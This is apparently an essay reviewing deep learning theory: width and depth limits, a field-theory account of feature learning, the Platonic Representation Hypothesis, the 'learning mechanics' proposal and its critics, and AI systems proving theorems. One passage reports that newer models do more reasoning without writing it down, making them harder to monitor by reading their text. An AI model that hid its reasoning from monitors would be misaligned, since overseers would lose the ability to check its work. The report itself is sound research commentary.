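If the width goes to infinity first, the squared length is exactly 1, no matter how many layers you then add. If the depth goes to infinity first, the signal dies out. If both grow together with their ratio fixed at 0.1, the squared length stays random.

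Similarly, *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou and Yang, 2023) cites a proof that the NTK of a plain network remains random when width and depth grow together, although it is deterministic when width grows first. The fixed kernel of NTK theory therefore describes plain networks that are much wider than they are deep.

Residual connections with the right scaling remove the problem. Suppose a network has L blocks and multiplies each block's output by 1/√L before adding it to the residual stream. Each block then changes the squared length by a random amount of about 2/√(Ln), and the L changes together amount to about 2/√n. At a width of 1,000 this is 6 per cent, whether the network has ten blocks or ten thousand. Hayou and Yang proved that the two limits *commute* for untrained networks of this kind, meaning that the order and relative speed of growth make no difference.

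Training complicates the proof because each layer's update depends on the initial weights of all the others. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) proves that the limits commute under μP for any fixed number of steps if the optimiser clips its gradients, which caps the size of each update. The network's typical distance from the limit is then at most a constant times 1/√n + 1/√L. Without clipping, the output still approaches the limit with high probability, but at any fixed width its mean square grows without bound as layers are added, because rare initial weights lead to enormous updates.

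The proof covers only linear networks. Other researchers had already shown that the limits commute during training when each block's output is multiplied by 1/L instead.

### Letting the data grow with the network

Taking the width to infinity while the dataset stays fixed also removes the scaling law for model size, which theorists want to explain. The usual remedy is a joint limit, in which the network and the dataset grow together at a fixed ratio. This preserves sampling error, as a calculation with random matrices illustrates. Suppose each example has N independent coordinates with variance 1, so that every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from P examples spread out between (1 − √(N/P))² and (1 + √(N/P))². With four times as many examples as coordinates, they range from 0.25 to 2.25, whether there are a thousand coordinates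 or a million. Letting P go to infinity first would make them all 1 and remove the sampling error.

Theorists have used joint limits to calculate learning curves for kernel regression and random features, and to solve some networks that learn features. Simon and colleagues cite recent derivations of the training dynamics and scaling laws of two-layer networks with quadratic activation functions. They think joint limits are probably needed to explain compute-optimal scaling, where the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But each solved nonlinear model covers only part of the behaviour of real networks, and no common framework yet connects these models.

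### From a fixed kernel to one that adapts

A group of physicists including Zohar Ringel, Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Moritz Helias has made the most sustained attempt to connect kernel theory with feature learning. They mostly study gradient descent with weight decay and added noise of strength T. After long enough training, the weights follow a Bayesian posterior distribution. *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language* (Ringel, 2025) uses methods from statistical field theory to calculate the probability of each output function f instead of tracking the weights.

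The starting point is an infinitely wide network with random weights. Its outputs form a *Gaussian process*, which means that its outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel K(x, x′) of this process is the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights. It is not the same as the NTK, but it also measures the similarity of inputs and stays fixed. After training on P examples, the probability of f is proportional to exp(−S), where

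S = ½ ∫∫ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′) dx dx′ + Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² / 2T

Ringel compares f to an elastic membrane pinned near the data points. The first term measures how much the membrane resists bending, and the second measures how strongly the pins hold it.

This formula reproduces important results of kernel theory. If T is large, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + T/P) of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. This is the learnability formula from kernel regression, with κ = T/P and T as the ridge. If T is small, the eigenfunctions that the network cannot learn act like extra noise. The sum of their eigenvalues is added to T, so a thousand such eigenvalues of 0.01 have about the same effect as a ridge of 10. This is why a kernel with a long tail of small eigenvalues may show no double-descent peak.

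To include feature learning, Ringel and colleagues let the kernel depend on the data. In a network with one hidden layer, three quantities determine one another:

1. The kernel determines the average error that remains on the training data.
2. This error pulls on the weights of each hidden neuron and changes their distribution.
3. The distribution of the weights determines the kernel.

The theory's kernel must satisfy all three relations. Under the standard scaling, the pull on each neuron vanishes as the width grows, and the kernel reduces to the fixed Gaussian-process kernel. If the target depends on only one direction in the input, symmetry reduces the problem to two unknowns: the variance of the weights along that direction and their variance in every other direction.

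Ringel's example is the target function z + εz³, where z is the input's component along a hidden direction and ε is small. In 50 dimensions there are 22,050 independent cubic patterns, so a rotation-invariant Gaussian process needs nearly 20,000 examples to learn 90 per cent of the cubic part, even after it has learned the linear part. A network with an adaptive kernel can use the linear part to find the direction, which makes the cubic part much easier to learn.

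The networks used to test this theory include a three-layer convolutional network that learned to imitate another network, and a five-layer one trained on CIFAR-10. The theory also describes sudden changes, known as phase transitions. In an experiment with 1,000 hidden neurons and 50 inputs, reversing the sign of a small cubic term in the target brought the distribution of the weights close to a phase transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel relate such transitions to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

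Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain how this theory contains the older one. The fixed Gaussian process is the limit in which examples are few compared with neurons, and feature learning appears when the numbers of examples and neurons grow in proportion. For deep linear networks, this joint limit changes only the scale of the kernel. This adaptation is weak because the noise-free prediction k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y contains the kernel once directly and once inverted, so rescaling the kernel leaves the average prediction unchanged. A more flexible approach lets the kernel change shape, and Helias and colleagues show how the two approaches are related.

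Other results connect the field theory with the feature-learning width limits. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer et al., 2024) found that scaling down a network's output makes the kernel adapt more strongly in every layer, which matches the rule that separates rich from lazy training. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) extended kernel adaptation to μP. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) instead accounts for feature learning by calculating the probabilities of rare functions that the Gaussian approximation describes poorly.

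The field theory therefore includes the Bayesian version of kernel theory, but it does not unify all seven families. Helias and colleagues leave out gradient descent without noise, which gives rise to the NTK. A theory of the final distribution also cannot predict when a network learns each component, or how the learning rate limits sharpness. Ringel argues for starting with the final distribution because overparameterised networks probably don't take exceptionally long to reach it, and because methods for studying it extend to training dynamics.

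Singular learning theory studies the same kind of posterior but takes a different limit. It keeps the network's size fixed while the number of examples grows, whereas the field theory lets both grow. Theories that take limits in different ways can make different predictions about the same finite network, as in the case of the plain network.

### Is there a common account to find?

Ringel describes an "explainability paradox" that limits what any such theory can do. If someone found easily solved equations for the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, nobody would need to train the network, which seems too good to be true for most practical tasks. Ringel therefore places more hope in universality, meaning behaviour that many different systems share. Universality can be precise in physics. For example, in a class of two-dimensional systems, correlations at the critical point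 fall with distance as a power law with an exponent of exactly ¼, whatever the microscopic details.

The closest thing to this in deep learning comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of models the same 10,000 samples of noise and used a copy-detection tool to count how often their outputs nearly matched. Models with different architectures and training methods agreed closely when the dataset was small, because large models all memorised the training images, and also when it was large and the images they generated were new. Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, did not show this agreement.

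The models agree on memorised images because the function that minimises the training loss exactly reproduces the training set. Their agreement on new images is more informative, because they must have departed from that function in similar ways, which suggests that they share an inductive bias.

Much of the agreement may nevertheless come from simple properties of the data. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained convolutional networks and transformers on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs. Given the same noise, the models still produced similar faces. A linear formula that used only the mean and covariance of the pixels predicted much of the result. When they divided the photographs so that the two sets had different means or variances, the models agreed much less. Any learner that captures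 the covariance would show some of this agreement, so the agreement is only partly evidence about deep networks.

Researchers have also looked for universality inside networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and tested it on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured the overlap. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

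*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. With some measures, unrelated representations look more similar as their number of dimensions grows. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions to estimate the scores chance alone would produce, then corrected for them. The correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall geometry, but left it near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence on the whole arrangement.

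Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, persisted as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, it may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

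They also found that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with this agreement. On the detailed captions, the overlap between vision and language models was just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that a single caption is a noisy description of a scene, and that correcting for this changes which models appear to agree best.

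Networks therefore seem to represent the same broad categories in their data, but there is no good evidence that they converge on one detailed representation. Similar representations can also have different causes. Simon and colleagues note that they arise from averaging over many neurons in random-feature models, and from the implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent in deep linear networks. A common theory of the coarse structure looks achievable, and much of it may be a theory of the data.

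### Real conflicts and different questions

Zhao notes that the same phenomenon in deep learning may be idealised in several incompatible ways. Two theories conflict only if they predict different values of the same measurable quantity for the same network. A generalisation bound of 3.8 nats does not conflict with a theory that predicts a loss of 2 nats, because the bound only rules out losses above 3.8. Measuring when the loss drops cannot yet decide between alternating gradient flows, symmetry breaking and singular learning theory, because only the theory of alternating gradient flows predicts those times.

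Experiments have settled some real conflicts between the theories. One was between fixed kernels and feature learning over how quickly error falls with more data, and another was between gradient flow and the central flow over sharpness. In both cases, the theory that experiments contradicted is still accurate in a narrower regime.

The conflict between Bayesian theory and gradient descent is harder to classify. Singular learning theory's prediction about the posterior was correct, but the switch from pentagon to hexagon did not occur during training. This result is evidence against using the posterior alone to predict where training will end, though it does not refute the theory.

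Two conflicts remain open. The 1/L and 1/√L scalings for very deep residual networks give different predictions about whether the best learning rate stays the same as blocks are added. The one-third law and the theory based on correlations between words give different data exponents for language models, so they cannot both describe the same large model at the same stage of a single pass over the same text.

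## How researchers differ on the prospects for a unified theory

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether the partial theories will merge. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors expect a physics-like theory of training to emerge. Some critics think such a theory would be too narrow to be called a theory, or that AI systems will develop one before people do. Others want a different mathematical foundation, or expect several kinds of explanation to coexist. Wilson thinks older theory already explains much of generalisation. Ziyin and colleagues hope that symmetry can unify the partial theories.

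### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues published their case for learning mechanics in April 2026. They have a stake in the answer, since Arthur Jacot introduced the neural tangent kernel and Jeremy Cohen led the work on the edge of stability. They offer five kinds of evidence and compare each with something that worked in physics:

| Evidence | Examples | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
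| Some simplified networks can be solved exactly | Deep linear networks, kernel regression | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom |
| Limits make networks simpler | Infinite width and depth | Gas with infinitely many particles |
| Aggregate quantities obey simple laws | Scaling laws, sharpness near 2/η | Laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm |
| Hyperparameters can be understood separately | μP, the central flow | Reynolds number |
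| Different systems behave alike | Diffusion models that generate the same images | Critical phenomena |

The Reynolds number combines a fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the width of the pipe, and engineers use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. Doubling the width and halving the speed leaves it unchanged. Engineers can use it without solving the equations of turbulent flow, and μP is similarly useful to people who can't calculate what a network will learn.

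The first two rows show that theorists can calculate some things. The third and fifth rows mostly show that there is something simple to explain, which is weaker evidence. Newton explained Kepler's laws about seventy years after they were published, and many regularities are never explained.

One regularity that still lacks a full explanation is the *neural feature ansatz*, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, then after training

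W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ

where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Suppose the output rises by 3 for each unit of one input and by 1 for each unit of another. The rule then predicts that the squared weights attached to the first input add up to nine times those attached to the second. The rule is inexact, but it often predicts the most important directions in the weights very well.

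Simon and colleagues want the eventual theory to meet seven requirements. It should be fundamental, so that any assumption about the weights or the training path is eventually derived from the training rule. It should be mathematical and predictive, with every major claim tested by experiment. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights in one account, and it should be intuitive. It should be useful enough to greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, help engineers design datasets and give AI safety work a firmer basis. Finally, it should be humble, meaning that theorists teach its limits along with its results.

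No existing theory meets all seven. For example, the central flow is mathematical and predictive, but theorists can't use it to work out what the network will represent.

Simon and colleagues also use "comprehensive" in a restricted sense. They want the theory to predict aggregate quantities and say it should not try to describe everything, because a map at full resolution would be as large as the world. They expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. A successful theory of this kind might predict a language model's loss, its sharpness and the overall geometry of its representations, but not which neurons help it recall the capital of France.

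### Past failures and large models

One objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, and that it has produced many new phenomena to study and attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Most of the successful results are indeed less than ten years old, including the neural tangent kernel (2018), μP (2020) and the central flow (2024). This makes past failure weak evidence against a theory, although it doesn't show that one will arrive.

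Critics also point to how much solvable models differ from large language models. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of language models will take a long time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories", which explain one part of the engineering but not the whole model. Their examples include scaling laws, μP, data attribution and some newer optimisers.

The *critical batch size* shows what a local theory can do. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps but use more examples, and so more computation. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed that the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss satisfy

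(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the smallest possible number of steps and E_min the smallest possible number of examples. If these are 10,000 steps and 10 million examples, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

The critical batch size here is 1,000, where training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum computation. Larger batches save few steps and waste a lot of computation. An engineer can use this result without knowing anything about what the network learns, which makes local theories attractive but also limits them. A collection of such theories could be very useful without becoming a unified theory.

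### A critical review and a partial change of mind

Later in April, a contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as LawrenceC (2026) reviewed the paper in *Quick Paper Review*. LawrenceC describes pessimism about theory among the people who build AI systems, academic researchers and most independent safety researchers. LawrenceC praises the paper as an overview and accepts several of its replies to critics, but finds the case for *some* theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one.

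One complaint is that the applications are weak. According to LawrenceC, theorists have mostly explained phenomena that engineers had already found, and the main exception, μP, can be derived by experiment or from a toy model. Deep learning engineers told LawrenceC that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for language models. Imbue, the company where Simon works, wrote in its announcement of the paper that μP is used to train language models at production scale. Both accounts can be true if μP is the only exception, but one case is weak evidence that theory will guide engineering.

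LawrenceC's claim that there are few new predictions about aggregate quantities is less convincing. There are not many, but the central flow predicted the size of the oscillations at the edge of stability, and Cagnetta and colleagues calculated data exponents from text statistics without fitting them to the learning curves.

The other complaint is that learning mechanics is too narrow. It would not reveal the algorithms inside any particular network, so it could not be used to audit one. LawrenceC concludes that even if it succeeded completely, it would not be "a scientific theory of deep learning". Simon and colleagues agree about what their theory would leave out, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the title.

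A commenter on the review drew a different lesson from the lack of applications. On this view, theorists now understand the learning process fairly well, so their failure to explain the best language models suggests that the missing complexity lies in the data. LawrenceC gave three replies:

- Theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and it failed too. The random-label experiment of that year had already shown that a theory of generalisation must refer to the particular function being learned, if not to the data.
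- Simple toy models of superposition, with much less mathematics, have been more productive. They led to sparse autoencoders, whose variants at least one leading AI company uses in production.
- Generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

LawrenceC then asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists, whether in the data or in the learning process. This is the hardest question for every camp, because aggregate quantities can follow regular patterns even if there is no compact explanation of what a large model can do.

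Three days after the review, LawrenceC partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The change came from learning how much μP owed to earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through untrained networks. LawrenceC had previously thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant individual, Greg Yang.

That work relied on the fact that the inputs to each neuron in a very wide network follow a Gaussian distribution, whose variance can be calculated layer by layer. In a network of ReLU neurons with n neurons per layer, no bias terms and weights of variance c/n, each layer multiplies the variance of the inputs by c/2, so it stays constant when c = 2. After 50 layers, it falls to about 0.5 per cent of its starting value if c = 1.8 and grows 117-fold if c = 2.2. Yang's theorems generalise this kind of calculation to whole training runs.

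This, together with the mean-field theory of networks with one hidden layer, gave deep learning theory at least one tradition with cumulative progress and predictions confirmed in practice. LawrenceC used to suggest singular learning theory or computation in superposition to mathematically minded newcomers, but now recommends this tradition.

LawrenceC's change of mind was limited. LawrenceC still considers it far from established that any theory will explain why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. LawrenceC also thinks the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter remain damning for the older bounds, and that the mean-field tradition doesn't address the puzzles they raised. The point about the mean-field tradition seems right, because μP shows how to keep training comparable as a network gets wider,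 which has little bearing on whether the network will generalise.

### Disagreement about the foundation

Jesse Hoogland, who has argued for singular learning theory, is more hostile to mainstream theory than LawrenceC but more hopeful about a unified theory. In 2023 Hoogland argued that theorists start from the wrong assumptions, take the wrong limits and measure the wrong quantities.

Hoogland criticises all three traditional branches of the subject. In approximation theory, the universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can represent almost any function, but they don't establish how large it must be. Theorems about the advantages of depth rely on artificial functions unlike anything in real data. In the study of generalisation, Hoogland rejects uniform convergence and thinks theorists oversell robustness to noise, the idea behind flat minima, compression and PAC-Bayes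 bounds. In optimisation, convergence guarantees depend on doubtful assumptions, including those of the neural tangent kernel. Hoogland also thinks theorists spend too much effort improving one another's bounds and too little explaining what experimenters observe.

The criticisms of uniform convergence and flatness have held up well. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples support the first, and flatness turned out to be an unreliable guide to test error. The criticism of compression looks less convincing now that description-length bounds give meaningful guarantees for large language models. Critics replied that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts non-trivial properties of real networks, and that kernel theory had done better by this standard than singular learning theory. Kernel theory still has the better record of predicting test error.

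Simon and colleagues think supporters of singular learning theory share their goal of a fundamental theory of learning but use different tools. They respond similarly to the statistical and information-theoretic traditions, agreeing that networks are probably biased towards simple functions and that learning is probably a form of compression. But neither these ideas nor the bounds explain how gradient descent brings this about. Hoogland and Simon therefore disagree more about whether to start from the Bayesian posterior or from the training process than about whether there will be a theory.

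### Explanations at several levels

Another objection is that people mainly care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients can't describe. Simon and colleagues respond with their analogy to physics, biology and psychology, and think all three levels of study are necessary.

They also propose a specific connection between learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that

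- a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations;
- a mechanism is located in a small part of the network;
- each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs;
- complex computations are built from simpler, reusable ones.

A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find phenomena for theorists to explain. For example, they found that networks learn waves to do modular addition, which alternating gradient flows now partly explain.

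Simon and colleagues compare the role learning mechanics could play to that of evolution in biology. The comparison suggests why the levels of explanation might never merge. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but biologists can't deduce the anatomy of a squid's eye from it and still have to dissect squid to learn it. Similarly, a short theory of training could be correct and still leave most of the work of understanding a particular network undone.

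Some philosophers doubt that explanations of networks can be unified. On the *unificationist* account of explanation, scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. In 2022, the philosopher Yunus Prasetya pointed out that complexity counts against an explanation on this account, though not on several others, and concluded that neural networks are not explainable by this standard. His argument is about explaining what complicated trained networks do, so it has much less force against a theory of training, which could cover many different networks with a few patterns of argument.

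In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks a related question about whether networks themselves understand the world. Freeborn defines a system as understanding a property of the world if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably connected to what it models, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

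Freeborn illustrates how this can happen by training a small network on 262,144 points to reproduce a smooth landscape defined by a short formula of cosines and exponentials. The network had 697 parameters, and because it used ReLU neurons, it could only build the landscape out of flat facets joined at their edges. The result looks much like the original, but the network contains nothing resembling the formula.

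If Freeborn is right about large networks too, interpretability researchers should expect to find a patchwork of mechanisms that is difficult to explain in a unified way. A simple theory could still explain how training produces the patchwork.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of neural networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in AI safety, with progress measured by experiment. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months,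 and research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change that have little to do with whether a full account is possible. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their text, and the company needs to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour. The change is therefore only weak evidence that a unified theory at this level is out of reach. It is even weaker evidence about learning mechanics, which does not try to describe individual mechanisms.

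### AI as theorist

Simon and colleagues give three replies to the objection that human theorists need not bother because AI systems will explain deep learning first. First, theory is already useful, so progress now will have benefits soon. Second, breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. Third, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can understand. LawrenceC found this answer the weakest of their responses to critics, mainly because of doubts about how useful current theory is.

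Events later in 2026 weakened the second reply. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an external force acts on the fluid, as Guillen notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical findings. Thompson writes in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026) that these included results in number theory, logic and theoretical computer science, and that many resolved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said after the October release that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research.

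Many open questions in deep learning lack the exact statement and agreed standard of proof that a famous mathematical conjecture has. For example, nobody has formulated the Discretisation Hypothesis precisely, and researchers who ask whether two models have similar representations still disagree about how to measure similarity. Developing a theory of deep learning therefore partly means finding the right definitions, and AI systems' success in proving theorems is only indirect evidence that they can do that.

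In another respect, deep learning suits AI theorists better than most sciences do, because its experiments run entirely on computers and small ones are cheap. An AI system could propose a law, train a thousand small networks to test it and revise it without waiting for a laboratory, so it is risky to assume that humans will supply the main ideas. The third reply holds up better. A theory that only an AI system could follow might predict training accurately, but people could not use it to check that system for themselves.

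Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, thinks human mathematicians can still contribute. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026) reports that he has co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will hold its first full research semester from January 2027. He wants to know how to look at the "pile of numbers" inside a network and extract what it has learned and how it makes decisions. This question is closer to interpretability than to learning mechanics, since it concerns what a particular network has learned. He argues that researchers still lack the right ideas, and that mathematicians are used to working without them. His November essay, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), describes mathematics as critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundations precisely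 and reproducibly.

### Where the forecasts differ

These positions imply different forecasts, and experiments or events could settle several of them.

**Scaling exponents.** Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to be able to solve within a decade. One is to calculate scaling exponents from measurements of the data, architecture and optimiser. A clear success would be to publish a prediction of the exponent for a large model on an unfamiliar kind of text before anyone trains the model, and then have training confirm it. Someone who shares LawrenceC's original view would expect theorists to keep explaining exponents after the fact. Supporters of a theory of data would expect the exponent to change with the text even if the network stays the same.

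Optimists, unlike sceptics, should expect theory to produce more methods as useful as μP. A new method should count as support for the optimists only if engineers adopt it for the largest models, had not already found it by trial and error, and could not have derived it from a short calculation about a toy network.

The Discretisation Hypothesis would be refuted if someone found a general advantage of finite networks that no change to an infinite network could reproduce.

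Defenders of singular learning theory expect the Bayesian posterior to determine much of where training takes a network's parameters. Researchers could test this by training a small network thousands of times and comparing how often training ends in each region of parameter space with that region's posterior probability.

A critic in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* doubted that the theory's leading terms dominate when networks begin to generalise. The critic was fairly confident of this for mildly overparameterised networks and more confident for strongly overparameterised ones, and invited a defender to register the opposite guess. Researchers could test the critic's view on networks small enough to sample accurately. They would find the number of examples at which the posterior begins to favour functions that generalise, then check whether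 the difference in λ ln n accounts for most of that preference.

If learning mechanics can support interpretability, theorists should be able to predict from the data and training method that some feature will not correspond to a single direction, before anyone looks inside the network. People who think the levels will remain separate would expect interpretability researchers to keep finding such exceptions before theorists predict them.

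Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved in the breakthroughs. They would be wrong if an AI system solved one of their ten problems after choosing the definitions, designing the experiments and finding the explanation itself. The question of what makes two representations similar would be an especially good test, because nobody can answer it by proving an existing conjecture.
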